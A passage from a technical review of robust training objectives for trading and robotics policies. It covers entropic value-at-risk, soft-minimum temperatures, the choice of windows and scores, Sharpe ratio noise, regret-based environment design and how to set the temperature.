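The equivalent α, 1 − exp(−KL), is the confidence level whose KL budget equals the adversary's KL divergence. Setting τ = 1 is modestly cautious for A but close to training on the mean for B. A trainer who starts with something like A and ends with something like B has therefore lost most of the protection without changing any setting. A fixed KL budget would have lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 and kept the weights the same.

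The high-temperature approximation explains how fast the protection fades. At a fixed temperature, entropic risk is roughly the mean loss plus v/(2τ), where v is the variance of the window scores. To approximate EVaR, add τC and choose the best τ, which is √(v/(2C)). The result is

EVaR ≈ mean loss + √(2Cv)

A fixed temperature penalises the variance of the scores, while entropic value-at-risk, which fixes a limit on KL divergence, penalises their standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation cuts the first penalty to a quarter and the second to a half.

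A fixed temperature weights the windows almost equally when the gaps between their scores are small relative to the temperature. This isn't necessarily a defect, because there is little reason to favour the lowest window once the gaps are smaller than the noise in the scores. A fixed budget keeps favouring it however small the gaps become. A fixed temperature suits a trainer who can say how large a gap in Sharpe ratio matters, and a fixed budget suits one who has a view on how far the future mix of conditions might depart from the past.

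Föllmer and Knispel describe a truncated measure that combines the two approaches, penalizing the adversary for each nat of relative entropy and also capping the total. Applied to windows, it would behave like the soft-minimum when the scores are close together, and would raise the temperature when one very low-scoring window would otherwise take nearly all the weight.

### Does soft-minimum training minimise EVaR?

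In the main text of the DeePM paper, Wood and colleagues describe maximising the soft-minimum as "mathematically equivalent" to minimising the dual form of EVaR, but their appendix supports a weaker statement. There they correctly write EVaR as a minimum over temperatures, then explain that their objective evaluates the expression inside that minimum at one temperature and omits the constant τC. The objective is therefore not equivalent to EVaR, though they also call it a "surrogate" and, in the abstract, a "proxy", which are both accurate.

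EVaR is the lowest value over all temperatures, so the value at any fixed τ is an upper bound on it, and training at that τ minimises the bound. How close the bound is depends on the policy. At α = 0.5 and τ = 1, the bound for policy A is 0.17 and its EVaR is 0.14. For policy B, the bound is −0.09 and the EVaR is −0.57. The loss in B's worst window, −0.5, is a tighter upper bound than −0.09. The fixed-temperature bound is loosest for policies whose losses vary little between windows, which are the policies robust training is supposed to find.

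The soft-minimum and EVaR can rank policies differently, even when α is set to match the budget the adversary uses under the soft-minimum. Their gradients do agree at that α, because the soft-minimum's adversarial weights at any policy are also EVaR's weights for that budget. If one gradient is zero, so is the other. At τ = 3, however, the soft-minimum is 0.85 for policy A and 0.79 for policy B, so it ranks A higher. The adversary uses 0.054 nats on A. With that budget, it can lower A's weighted mean score to 0.68 and B's to 0.74, so EVaR ranks B higher.

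This disagreement cannot arise when the losses are convex in the policy's parameters, because every stationary point of the joint search over policies and temperatures is then a global minimum. Losses are generally not convex in a neural network's weights, so this guarantee does not extend to neural network policies.

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* uses the correct relationship. A trainer can find the policy with the best EVaR by finding the best policy at each temperature, adding the term that depends on the budget, and keeping the best result overall. In the example, B is the better of the two policies at τ = 0.6, the temperature at which it attains its EVaR for 0.054 nats. Except in the limiting case where only the worst window counts, every policy that is optimal for EVaR is also optimal for entropic risk at some temperature, but the trainer doesn't know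 that temperature in advance. DeePM's results are therefore evidence about a soft-minimum at one chosen temperature, and a trainer who minimised EVaR on the same data might get a different policy.

### With few windows, EVaR is the hard minimum

Putting all the weight on one of n windows costs ln n nats. If the budget is at least that large, the adversary can afford to do so, and EVaR is simply the worst loss. This happens when

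α ≥ 1 − 1/n

With four windows, any α from 0.75 upwards gives the hard minimum. At the conventional 95% level, the budget restricts the adversary only if there are more than 20 windows, and five years of 63-day windows gives exactly 20. When k windows tie for the worst loss, the threshold falls to 1 − k/n (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler), and the adversary spreads the weight evenly among those k windows.

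Confidence levels from finance can therefore mislead when applied to windows. At 95%, a risk manager with thousands of daily returns still averages over many bad days, but a trainer with 20 quarterly scores is training on one quarter. The soft-minimum has no such threshold, though at low temperatures it can give most windows tiny weights.

### Coherence and diversification

Part of EVaR's appeal in finance is that it is coherent, meaning it has four properties. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk. If one set of losses is never higher than another, its risk is not higher either. Multiplying every loss by a positive constant multiplies the risk by the same constant (positive homogeneity). The risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity), so the measure never penalises diversification.

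VaR is not subadditive, which means that the VaR of two strategies held together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose each strategy loses £10 in one of four windows, a different one for each, and breaks even in the other three. At α = 0.75, each has a VaR of zero, but an investor who holds both loses £10 in two of the four windows and has a VaR of £10. CVaR and EVaR are both £10 for each strategy and £10 for the pair, which is below the sum of £20.

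Entropic risk at a fixed temperature lacks positive homogeneity, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows with a coin-toss example. At τ = 1, policy A's entropic risk is −0.52. Doubling all its losses and gains changes the risk to −0.31 rather than doubling it to −1.04, because the gaps between windows double while the temperature stays the same. Entropic risk does have the weaker property of convexity, meaning that the risk of a blend of two positions is at most the same blend of their risks.

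The difference matters when independent risks accumulate. Föllmer and Knispel consider n independent positions with the same distribution. At a fixed temperature, the risk per position does not depend on n, but with a fixed budget it falls towards the expected loss as n grows. The excess over the expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For normally distributed losses with a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 3 nats, the excess is 2.45 for a single position and 0.245 per position for a hundred.

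Specialists disagree about whether positive homogeneity is desirable. Föllmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, find coherence "less compelling" than convexity, because it implies that any multiple of an acceptable position is also acceptable. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) argues against using positively homogeneous measures as regulatory limits, because an investor whose profitable position passes the limit may be able to scale it up indefinitely and still pass. No such measure can rule this out in advance unless it is as strict as the worst-case measure. The dispute matters little for policies scored by Sharpe ratio, since scaling up every position leaves the ratio unchanged.

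The guarantee about diversification, however, does not carry over to Sharpe ratios. It requires the loss from two positions held together to equal the sum of their separate losses. This holds for losses measured in money but not for a negated Sharpe ratio, because the standard deviation it divides by depends on the positions. If two policies have uncorrelated returns, equal volatility and a Sharpe ratio of −0.5 in the worst window, putting half the money in each leaves the average loss unchanged but reduces volatility by a factor of √2, so the Sharpe ratio falls to −0.71. If α is high enough for EVaR to equal the worst loss, EVaR rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The objective therefore penalizes the blend, even though most investors would prefer its lower volatility at the same average loss.

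Convexity fails for the same reason. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti prove that minimising a coherent measure is a convex problem when the loss is convex in the positions, but a negative Sharpe ratio is not convex in them. EVaR of negative Sharpe ratios is coherent as a function of the list of window losses, but not as a function of the portfolio, which is what an investor diversifies.

### Flat or exponential weights

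CVaR and EVaR can weight the same windows very differently with the same KL budget. At α = 0.5, CVaR gives policy A's windows weights of 0, 0, 0.50 and 0.50, while EVaR gives them 0.03, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.80. Both sets of weights have a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from equal weights.

CVaR's cap on the weight of any one window is useful when scores are noisy or some of the data may be faulty. With 40 windows and α = 0.9, CVaR puts at most 25% of the weight on one window, while EVaR can put about 77% on a single disastrous quarter. A Sharpe ratio over 63 days has a standard error of about 2, so much of that quarter's bad score could be chance, and the policy would then learn mainly from noise.

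The drawback of the cap is that CVaR discards a lot of information. In the same example, it trains on four windows and gives the other 36 no weight, and a window can drop out of the tail abruptly when its score passes another's. CVaR also weights all losses in the tail equally. If policy A scored 0.25 in both window 3 and window 4, instead of 1.0 and −0.5, its worst window would be much better and its EVaR would improve, but its CVaR at α = 0.5 would be unchanged.

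EVaR also gives some credit for doing better in good windows, which CVaR does not. This credit is limited, which should partly reassure a trainer worried about dependence on favourable periods. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler point out that when the losses below VaR improve without limit, EVaR generally falls only as far as CVaR. Policy A's EVaR at α = 0.5 could not drop below −0.25, however well it did in windows 1 and 2.

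Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti compared EVaR with CVaR on a real portfolio problem and reported that EVaR could find portfolios with better expected returns and better VaR at high confidence levels. They reweighted individual return observations and used a loss that was convex in the positions, so the result only indirectly supports using EVaR on a few dozen Sharpe ratios, where CVaR is the safer choice. EVaR makes more sense when each window's score is reliable and the severity of the worst failures matters, as it might for a robot that engineers can test many times in every environment.

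## Choosing the windows and the performance measure

A soft-minimum can protect a policy only against differences that show up between windows. Before setting a temperature, the trainer therefore has to decide how to divide the history into windows and how to score each one.

### What the adversary can reweight

The simplest windows are calendar blocks. Wood and colleagues feed their network 84 trading days at a time, use the first 21 to warm up its memory and score the other 63, so no day counts in two windows. These blocks guard against a future with more bad quarters than the past, but they hide anything that averages out within a quarter. Suppose a policy earns 0.15% a day for 53 days and loses 0.5% a day in a two-week crash, with a daily standard deviation of 0.8% throughout. The crash costs it 5%, yet its Sharpe ratio for the quarter is about 0.9, which looks ordinary. The scores also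 depend on where the boundaries fall. If the same crash is split evenly between two quarters, both score about 1.9, whereas if it falls entirely in one, that quarter scores 0.9 and the other 3.0.

Overlapping windows, with a new one starting every day, remove the dependence on boundaries, but they don't isolate the crash, since any 63-day window that contains it also contains 53 other days. They also make the sample look larger than it is, because five years of data give 20 separate quarters or 1,198 overlapping ones. At α = 0.95, the adversary in entropic value-at-risk can put all its weight on a twentieth of the windows, which is one separate quarter or 60 overlapping ones. Those 60 can start on consecutive days and cover less than six months in total, so the adversary can still concentrate on one bad period. *Squeezed Covariance Matrix Estimation* (2025), which compares portfolios over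 rolling 36-month windows, corrects its significance tests for this overlap, but a soft-minimum makes no such correction. Days near the end of the record fall in fewer windows, so the most recent data count for less.

If the data carry regime labels, a window can consist of all the days with one label. This solves the problem of the two-week crash, because one window then holds the crash days from many years. However, combining episodes hides the differences between them, so a policy that profits from one crash and fails in the next can still get a moderate score. With four labels, equal starting weights also give crash days a quarter of the total weight even at a very high temperature, although they may be only 5% of the history. Using each label's share of the days as its starting weight avoids this.

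When there are no labels, a statistical model can infer them. QuantPedia's *Does More History Help?* (2026) uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the market moves between a few unobserved states and estimates them from measures of stress such as volatility and credit spreads. It compared four models trained on data starting in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. The models with shorter histories were favoured when judged by how well they predicted new data, but they had failed to capture crisis regimes. If the model has not separated crises from ordinary weeks, the adversary cannot put extra weight on the crises.

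QuantPedia also warns that the usual "smoothed" labels use later data, which inflates the results of any strategy that trades on them. Smoothed labels are safer for sorting training days into windows, provided the policy doesn't take them as input and the labelling model doesn't use the test data.

In robotics, a window can be a simulated environment. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, describe terrain for four-legged robots with eight numbers, such as the height of the stairs and the steepness of the slope. A trainer can include conditions that have never occurred and rerun each one until its score is precise. Market history allows neither. However, training protects the policy only against conditions that the simulator models. Simulators can also produce terrain that no policy could cross, and an adversary that looks for the lowest score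 may choose it.

### How much of a window's score is luck

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how accurately a sample of returns measures a Sharpe ratio. In the simplest case, returns are independent and the daily ratio is small. The average of n daily returns has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is their standard deviation. Dividing by σ gives a standard error of about 1/√n for the daily Sharpe ratio, and annualising multiplies this by √252:

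standard error ≈ √(252/n) = 1/√(years of data)

This is 2.0 for a 63-day window and 0.25 for 16 years. *Cleaning correlation matrices with external information* (2026) applies the same rule to a 26-year record and gets 0.2. Even a decade of data leaves a lot of doubt. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the stock market's Sharpe ratio from 2011 to 2020.

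The same source has a longer formula that allows for skewness and fat tails, but these matter little with daily data. For an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0, a skewness of −1 and an excess kurtosis of 10 raise the standard error by only about 4%. Correlation between one day's return and the next can matter more. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), summarising Lo, notes that it can make the usual square-root-of-time conversion to an annual ratio misleading. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) adds that standard inference can be biased when a model has learned the trading rule from data, even if researchers measure performance on a separate sample.

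The next table shows how window length affects the search for bad periods. The fourth column is for a hypothetical policy whose true Sharpe ratio is 1.0 throughout 16 years, so any variation between windows is luck. The last column is for one whose true ratio is −3.0 in one quarter and 1.0 the rest of the time, with the same volatility throughout.

| Window length | Windows in 16 years | Standard error | Lowest score expected from luck alone | True score of the window with the terrible quarter |
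|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 64 | 2.0 | −3.7 | −3.0 |
| 1 year | 16 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 years | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The terrible quarter stands out most in 63-day windows, where it is two standard errors below the rest. The gap shrinks to one standard error in one-year windows and half a standard error in four-year windows. In general, a window should be about as long as the regime it is meant to detect. A longer window dilutes the bad stretch faster than it reduces the noise, while a shorter one adds noise without making the stretch look any worse.

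Even the best window length isn't good enough here, because in every row luck alone produces a lower minimum than the terrible quarter's true score. With 63-day windows, the terrible quarter would have the lowest measured score less than half the time. The rest of the time, the adversary would give the most weight to an ordinary quarter that happened to go badly.

*Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) studies the reverse of this problem, in which the strategy with the highest measured Sharpe ratio may not be the best one. One remedy it discusses is the James–Stein estimator, which pulls noisy estimates towards a common value. If true scores varied between quarters with a standard deviation of 1.0 and the noise had a standard deviation of 2.0, only a fifth of the variance in measured scores would come from true differences between quarters. A quarter that scored −3 against an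 average of 1 would then have an estimated true score of 0.2. Shrinking every score this way has the same effect on the adversarial weights as multiplying the temperature by five.

Simulated environments have the same problem when each one gets only a few trials. Gilewicz and colleagues consider 2,000 terrains, where a robot has a 50% chance of success on each. After four attempts per terrain, the success rate on the worst quarter of terrains appears to be 0.19. They avoid this bias by using one set of attempts to find the worst terrains and another to score them. A trainer can always run more attempts in a simulator but cannot rerun a market quarter.

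### Returns, Sharpe ratios and costs

The simplest score is the raw return in each window, but the lowest return often comes from the most volatile window, and a policy can raise that score by shrinking every position, without making better decisions. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the Sharpe ratio does, prevents this. Wood and colleagues use the Sharpe ratio because it matches a portfolio manager's aim of earning the most per unit of risk, and because, for windows of equal length, it is proportional to the t-statistic, which measures how clearly the average return differs from zero.

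The Sharpe ratio does not measure the size of a loss. A policy that loses 0.5% in a quarter with an annual volatility of 2% has the same Sharpe ratio, −1.0, as one that loses 5% with a volatility of 20%. A fund that mainly fears large losses should either keep the policy's volatility steady or score windows by return.

Scores should also be net of trading costs, since a policy that trades heavily can look good in windows where it would have lost money. But charging the full cost during training is not always best. Wood and colleagues trained DeePM with different fractions of their estimated costs, then tested each version with the full costs. Training without costs gave a net Sharpe ratio of 0.56, with positions lasting about 5 days on average. Full costs gave 0.70 and 19 days, and half costs gave 0.93 and 7 days. They attribute the better result from half costs to averaging the positions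 of 25 networks, whose trades partly cancel, so the combined policy pays less than the networks would separately. Someone training a single network has less reason to discount the costs.

### Hopeless windows and regret

In worst-case training, a low raw return or Sharpe ratio can mean either that the policy did badly or that no policy could have done well in that window, and the adversary treats the two cases alike. Regret distinguishes them because it subtracts the policy's score from the best score achievable in the window.

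Suppose there are two windows and two policies, C and D, and that the best achievable scores are known. The temperature is 0.5.

| | Hopeless window | Improvable window |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable score | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Policy C: score | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Policy D: score | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| Policy C: regret | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Policy D: regret | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial weights for C, using scores | 0.95 | 0.05 |
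| Adversarial weights for C, using regret | 0.06 | 0.94 |

With raw scores, 95% of the gradient for policy C comes from a window where it can gain at most 0.1. A gain of 0.01 in that window would outweigh a loss of up to 0.20 in the improvable one. C also has a higher soft-minimum than D, 0.32 against 0.25, although D gives up only 0.1 in one window and gains 1.3 in the other. With regret, nearly all the weight moves to the improvable window. The entropic risk of the regrets is 1.18 for C and 0.20 for D, so D ranks well ahead of C.

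*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proves that worst-case training on raw losses can go wrong in this way when some conditions are noisier than others. In its example, a quantity always equals 0.1 under one condition and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under another. A learner must guess either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

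- Guessing 0.3 gives average losses of 0.04 and 0.29.
- Guessing 0.6 gives average losses of 0.25 and 0.26.

The worst-case rule picks 0.6 because the larger of its two losses is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But no guess could get below 0.25 under the noisy condition, so choosing 0.6 reduces the loss there only slightly, while raising it much more under the first condition. If regret is the extra loss relative to the better of the two guesses under each condition, the largest regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) notes that the problem is especially serious when the training groups differ substantially, as market regimes do.

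Minimizing the largest regret can also select a poor candidate. Agarwal and Zhang describe one candidate with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 under two conditions, and another with losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second is clearly better overall. However, a third candidate, with losses of zero and 1.0, sets the benchmark for the first condition. The largest regrets of the first two candidates are then 0.5 and just over 0.5, so the rule picks the first, even though it does much worse under the second condition. The danger is greatest when the benchmark for each condition comes from a specialist that fails elsewhere.

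Regret is also the wrong measure for someone who cannot survive a large loss. If a fund must close after losing 20%, it makes no difference that the best possible policy would have lost 18%.

### Evidence from environment design

Most experiments on regret come from unsupervised environment design, a branch of reinforcement learning in which a program chooses the training environments, or "levels", as the policy learns. This program has more freedom than an adversary that reweights existing windows, because it can build new levels.

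In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) rewarded a maze builder for lowering a learner's score. This gave it an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals, which teach the learner nothing. Their alternative, PAIRED, adds a second learner and rewards the builder for regret, estimated as the second learner's best result in a maze minus the first learner's average result. An impossible maze gives both learners the same score, so the builder gets no reward for it. If quicker solutions score higher, the builder gets the most reward from the easiest maze that only the second learner can solve, and the mazes get harder as the first learner improves.

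The team then tested the learners on mazes designed by people. On one called Labyrinth, the PAIRED learner succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the learner trained against the score-lowering builder and 0% for the one trained on random levels. On a harder maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. In another experiment, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the score-lowering adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, while PAIRED kept the task possible.

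PAIRED's regret estimate is only as good as its second learner. Most later methods instead estimate regret from the policy's own experience. They generate random levels, keep the ones with the highest estimated regret and replay them. One common estimate, positive value loss, measures how far the policy's returns exceeded its predictions. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the policy has achieved on the level.

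*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked both estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. Maximum Monte Carlo tended to rise with the policy's success rate, and positive value loss was only weakly related to whether the policy had anything left to learn. As a result, the policies spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The estimates were probably poor because the robot sees only part of its surroundings and so predicts its own returns badly.

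To isolate the effect of unsolvable levels, they also scored each level by the policy's failure rate, which closely matches regret if every level is solvable. This score did about as well as the best method in the study when limited to solvable levels, but performed poorly when unsolvable levels were included, because their failure rate is always 100%. This supports the theory of regret, but also shows that applying it depends heavily on knowing what is achievable.

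Rutherford and colleagues' own method needs no benchmark. It scores a level by p(1−p), where p is the success rate, so it favours levels that the policy solves about half the time. It beat the standard methods in four sets of tasks. However, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that it did poorly in mazes where the learner sometimes had to fetch a key to open a door. Such mazes were rare among the random levels, and the older regret estimates also failed to find them.

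Mead and colleagues instead find the point in an attempt when the policy's prospects were best, and measure how far they fell afterwards. This estimate can be too high for impossible levels, so they score any level that the policy has never solved as zero. With the new estimate, replaying levels worked much better in the key mazes. The drawback is that possible levels also score zero until the policy first solves them.

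Learning can stall even if regret is known exactly. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show that this can happen once the policy has reduced its largest regret as far as possible. The adversary keeps choosing levels where no further improvement is possible, even though the policy could still improve on others. Their method, ReMiDi, continues learning on those other levels. A soft-minimum of regret is less vulnerable because it always gives the other windows some weight, but progress could still be very slow at a low temperature.

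Recent work has not settled on how to estimate regret. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the best achievable return is rarely available, and reports the criticism that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare. *PACE* (2026) objects that PAIRED tends to select levels beyond the learner's current ability, and bases its own method on how much a trial update on a level changes the policy's parameters.

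The broadest comparison is less favourable to regret than the early maze results. Gilewicz and colleagues compared fourteen ways of choosing training terrain on five simulated robots, with five runs of each. No method was among the best on every robot and every set of test terrains. PAIRED was among the best on only one robot, Spot, where all fourteen methods scored within 3.8 percentage points of each other on the main test. On the Go1, policies trained with PAIRED succeeded on 29% of moderately difficult terrains, while those trained on uniformly easy random terrain succeeded on 62% with half as much simulation. A hand-designed rule that raises the difficulty when a robot succeeds was among the best most often. Much of the benefit of choosing levels may therefore come from starting with easy ones.

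Together, these experiments give good evidence against using raw scores when some environments are hopeless, but much weaker evidence for using estimated regret over simpler ways of avoiding those environments.

### Benchmarks for market windows

Regret is harder to estimate in markets than in mazes. If a separate policy is trained on each quarter and its score is used as the benchmark, a flexible network can memorise the 63 days. Even the best of 100 independent strategies with no skill would have a Sharpe ratio of about 5 in a typical quarter. The adversarial weights depend only on the gaps between windows, so they would not change if luck raised every benchmark by the same amount. But the best score would vary by about 0.9 from quarter to quarter, so the weights would partly reflect luck.

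A safer benchmark is a simple fixed rule, such as holding every asset but less of the more volatile ones. Its score is not the best achievable, but it gives some idea of how favourable each window was. Subtracting it can also cancel some of the luck, because the rule and the trained policy trade through the same events. *Cleaning correlation matrices with external information* similarly notes that differences between strongly correlated portfolios are easier to measure than the Sharpe ratio of either one. If two policies' returns have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between their 63-day Sharpe ratios is about 1.3, compared with 2.0 for each alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the difference is as noisy as either ratio alone. DeePM's returns had a correlation of 0.52 with this kind of passive portfolio, so subtracting the portfolio's score would adjust for how favourable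 each quarter was but would not reduce the noise.

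## Setting the temperature

After choosing the windows and the score, the trainer must choose the temperature τ, which determines how conservative the policy will be. Wood and colleagues call τ a "robustness control". A sensible value depends on the scale of the scores, the number of windows and how much of each score is luck, so a temperature that suits one project can be far too low or too high for another.

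### The units of τ

The soft-minimum first divides every score by τ, so τ has the same units as the score. Multiplying all the scores and τ by the same number therefore leaves the adversarial weights unchanged and multiplies the soft-minimum by that number. If the scores are annualised Sharpe ratios and τ = 1, a window that scores one point lower than another gets 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores 2.3 points lower gets ten times the weight.

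Policy B's gaps are one fifth of A's, so B needs τ = 0.2 to get the weights that A gets at τ = 1.

Changing the units of the score without rescaling τ is an easy mistake. A daily Sharpe ratio is about 16 times smaller than an annualised one, so τ = 1 for annualised ratios corresponds to τ = 0.063 for daily ones. Leaving τ at 1 with daily ratios would make the training objective almost the plain mean. Wood and colleagues include the factor √252 in the Sharpe ratio for evaluation but omit it from their formula for the pooled ratio in training, so anyone borrowing a temperature from DeePM should check which version the code uses.

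One way to choose a starting value is to decide how much more a bad window should count than a good one. If a gap of g points should multiply the weight by r, then τ = g/ln r. For a quarter with a Sharpe ratio of −1 to count five times as much as a quarter with +1, τ must be 2/ln 5, or about 1.2.

The choice of τ can also decide which policy wins:

| τ | Soft-minimum of A | Soft-minimum of B | Preferred policy | Effective windows, A | Effective windows, B |
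|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.22 | 0.70 | B | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.76 | B | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.78 | B | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.79 | B | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.80 | A | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The preference between A and B switches at a temperature τ of about 2.3. Whether τ should be above or below 2.3 can't be calculated, because it depends on how much average performance someone is willing to give up for a better worst quarter. The person whose money is at stake may find it easier to choose between A and B than to name a temperature. If they prefer B, τ needs to be below 2.3, and their choices between a few more made-up pairs of policies would narrow the range.

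### The effective number of windows

The last two columns of the table give the effective number of windows, which is one divided by the sum of the squared adversarial weights:

effective number = 1 / Σ qᵢ²

This number is n when n windows have equal weights and 1 when one window has all the weight. For policy A at τ = 1 it is 1.9, so the gradient is about as concentrated as if it came from two equally weighted windows, although all four have some weight. Recording the number throughout training is useful because it can change a lot while τ stays the same. If training turned A into B at τ = 1, the number would rise from 1.9 to 3.8.

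Statisticians use the same formula in importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting data from another. The adversary similarly reweights past windows to represent a harsher future. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective number to the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the weights are from equal. For n windows, the effective number is n/(1 + χ²).

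The count based on KL divergence, n × exp(−KL), is never lower than the effective number and can be much higher. Suppose one of 40 windows has half the weight and the other 39 share the rest equally. The effective number is 3.9, while the KL-based count is 12.5. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the influence of rare, very large ones. The effective number is therefore the better measure for a trainer worried about a single unlucky quarter.

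KL divergence is more useful for judging whether there are enough windows. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting, accurate reweighting takes a sample of about exp(KL), which is 20 windows for EVaR at α = 0.95. With fewer than 20 windows, EVaR equals the worst loss.

That many windows is a bare minimum. In the version of the theorem in *Beyond exponential tilting*, one part of the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes sixteen times as many windows. When a sample is too small, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests either collecting more data or tempering the weights to make them closer to equal. An engineer with a simulator can do either, but a trader can't collect more past quarters, so the trader's practical remedy is to temper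 the weights by raising τ.

### Few windows make a policy look better than it is

If the windows in the training history are random draws from a large population of possible windows, their soft-minimum is, on average, higher than the population's.

To prove this, let X be the average of exp(−pᵢ/τ) over the n windows in the sample. X varies from sample to sample, but its expected value, E[X], equals the population average. The function −ln x is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

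E[−τ ln X] ≥ −τ ln E[X]

The left side is the expected soft-minimum of a sample, and the right side is the soft-minimum of the population. They are equal only if X never varies.

The gap between the sample and population soft-minimum can be large when bad periods are rare. For example, a policy might have a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 in nine quarters out of ten and −2.0 in the tenth, measured without error. At τ = 0.5, its population soft-minimum is −0.86. The soft-minimum of a four-quarter sample averages 0.19, because about two thirds of such samples contain no bad quarter. With 20 quarters, the average is −0.63.

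Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, prove the same result for losses, where a sample understates entropic risk. They also simulated an insurer that sets its premium using 50 to 500 past losses, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. The more risk-averse insurers set their premiums significantly too low even with 500 losses. Greater risk aversion corresponds to a lower τ, which makes entropic risk depend more on rare events that the sample may have missed.

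Sadana and colleagues estimate the error and correct for it. They fit a distribution with a component for the tail, draw artificial samples from it and measure how far those samples understate the distribution's risk. Resampling the observed losses is not enough, because the new samples also lack the missing disasters. Applying their method to trading windows would require an assumption about quarters worse than any on record, which is hard to make with only 20 or 60 observations.

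### Noise makes a policy look worse than it is

Luck within each window has the opposite effect. Suppose each measured score is the true score plus independent Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The average of exp(−noise/τ) is exp(s²/(2τ²)), so noise multiplies the population average of the exponentials by that factor. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −τ gives

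soft-minimum of measured scores = soft-minimum of true scores − s²/(2τ)

The standard error of a 63-day Sharpe ratio is about 2, which makes low temperatures very sensitive to luck:

| Effect of noise with s = 2 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the population soft-minimum | 2 | 10 |
| Weight on a window with bad luck of one standard error, relative to one with average luck | 7.4 times | 22,000 times |
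| KL divergence due to noise alone, s²/(2τ²) | 2 nats | 50 nats |
| Minimum number of windows, exp(KL) | 7 | 5 × 10²¹ |

These falls assume an unlimited number of windows. With 64 quarters and a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 in each, the lowest measured score averages about −3.7. At τ = 0.2 the soft-minimum can be at most 0.83 above the lowest score, so on average it lies between −3.7 and −2.9. The fall is four or five points instead of ten because 64 quarters don't include the extreme bad luck that dominates the population value. More quarters of the same length would bring the fall closer to ten. Only less noisy scores, from longer windows or repeated trials, would reduce the penalty.

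If the noise is the same for every policy, the term s²/(2τ) lowers all their population values equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The noise in Sharpe ratios is roughly the same across policies, because a Sharpe ratio's standard error depends mainly on the length of the window. But with raw returns, a policy with twice the volatility has twice the noise and therefore four times the penalty.

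Even when the ranking doesn't change, a gradient estimated from a limited history puts too much weight on unlucky windows. If all 64 quarters have the same true score, the unluckiest one typically gets about 30% of the weight at τ = 1 and more than 95% at τ = 0.2. Training then adjusts the policy to whatever happened in that quarter.

The noise calculation suggests a floor for τ. The minimum number of windows, exp(s²/(2τ²)), equals the actual number n when

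τ = s/√(2 ln n)

For s = 2, the temperature floor is about 0.7 with 64 windows and 0.8 with 20. Below the floor, there are too few windows to average out the noise, even by the most lenient standard. A temperature well above it would be safer. At τ = 2, a quarter that looks one standard error worse because of bad luck gets 2.7 times the weight of one with average luck, and the objective still ranks B above A.

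### Ways to choose τ

A trainer can fix the effective number of windows and let the temperature τ vary. The effective number never falls as τ rises, so bisection can find the τ that gives, say, half the number of windows. This works whatever the units of the score, and it prevents one quarter from getting nearly all the weight. But τ shrinks as the scores get closer together, even when the remaining gaps are smaller than the noise. Adding a minimum τ avoids this.

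Fixing the KL budget suits someone with a view on the future mix of conditions, but it has the same drawback. Choosing the budget by convention is also risky. Gotoh and colleagues found that picking a 90% confidence level regardless of the data and the objective can produce very conservative solutions. They recommend trying a range of robustness levels on resampled data and plotting the mean of the resulting reward against its variance. The trainer can then stop where reducing the variance further would lower the mean too much. With trading windows, the trainer could resample whole quarters, but retraining a large network for every sample and temperature would take a lot of computing.

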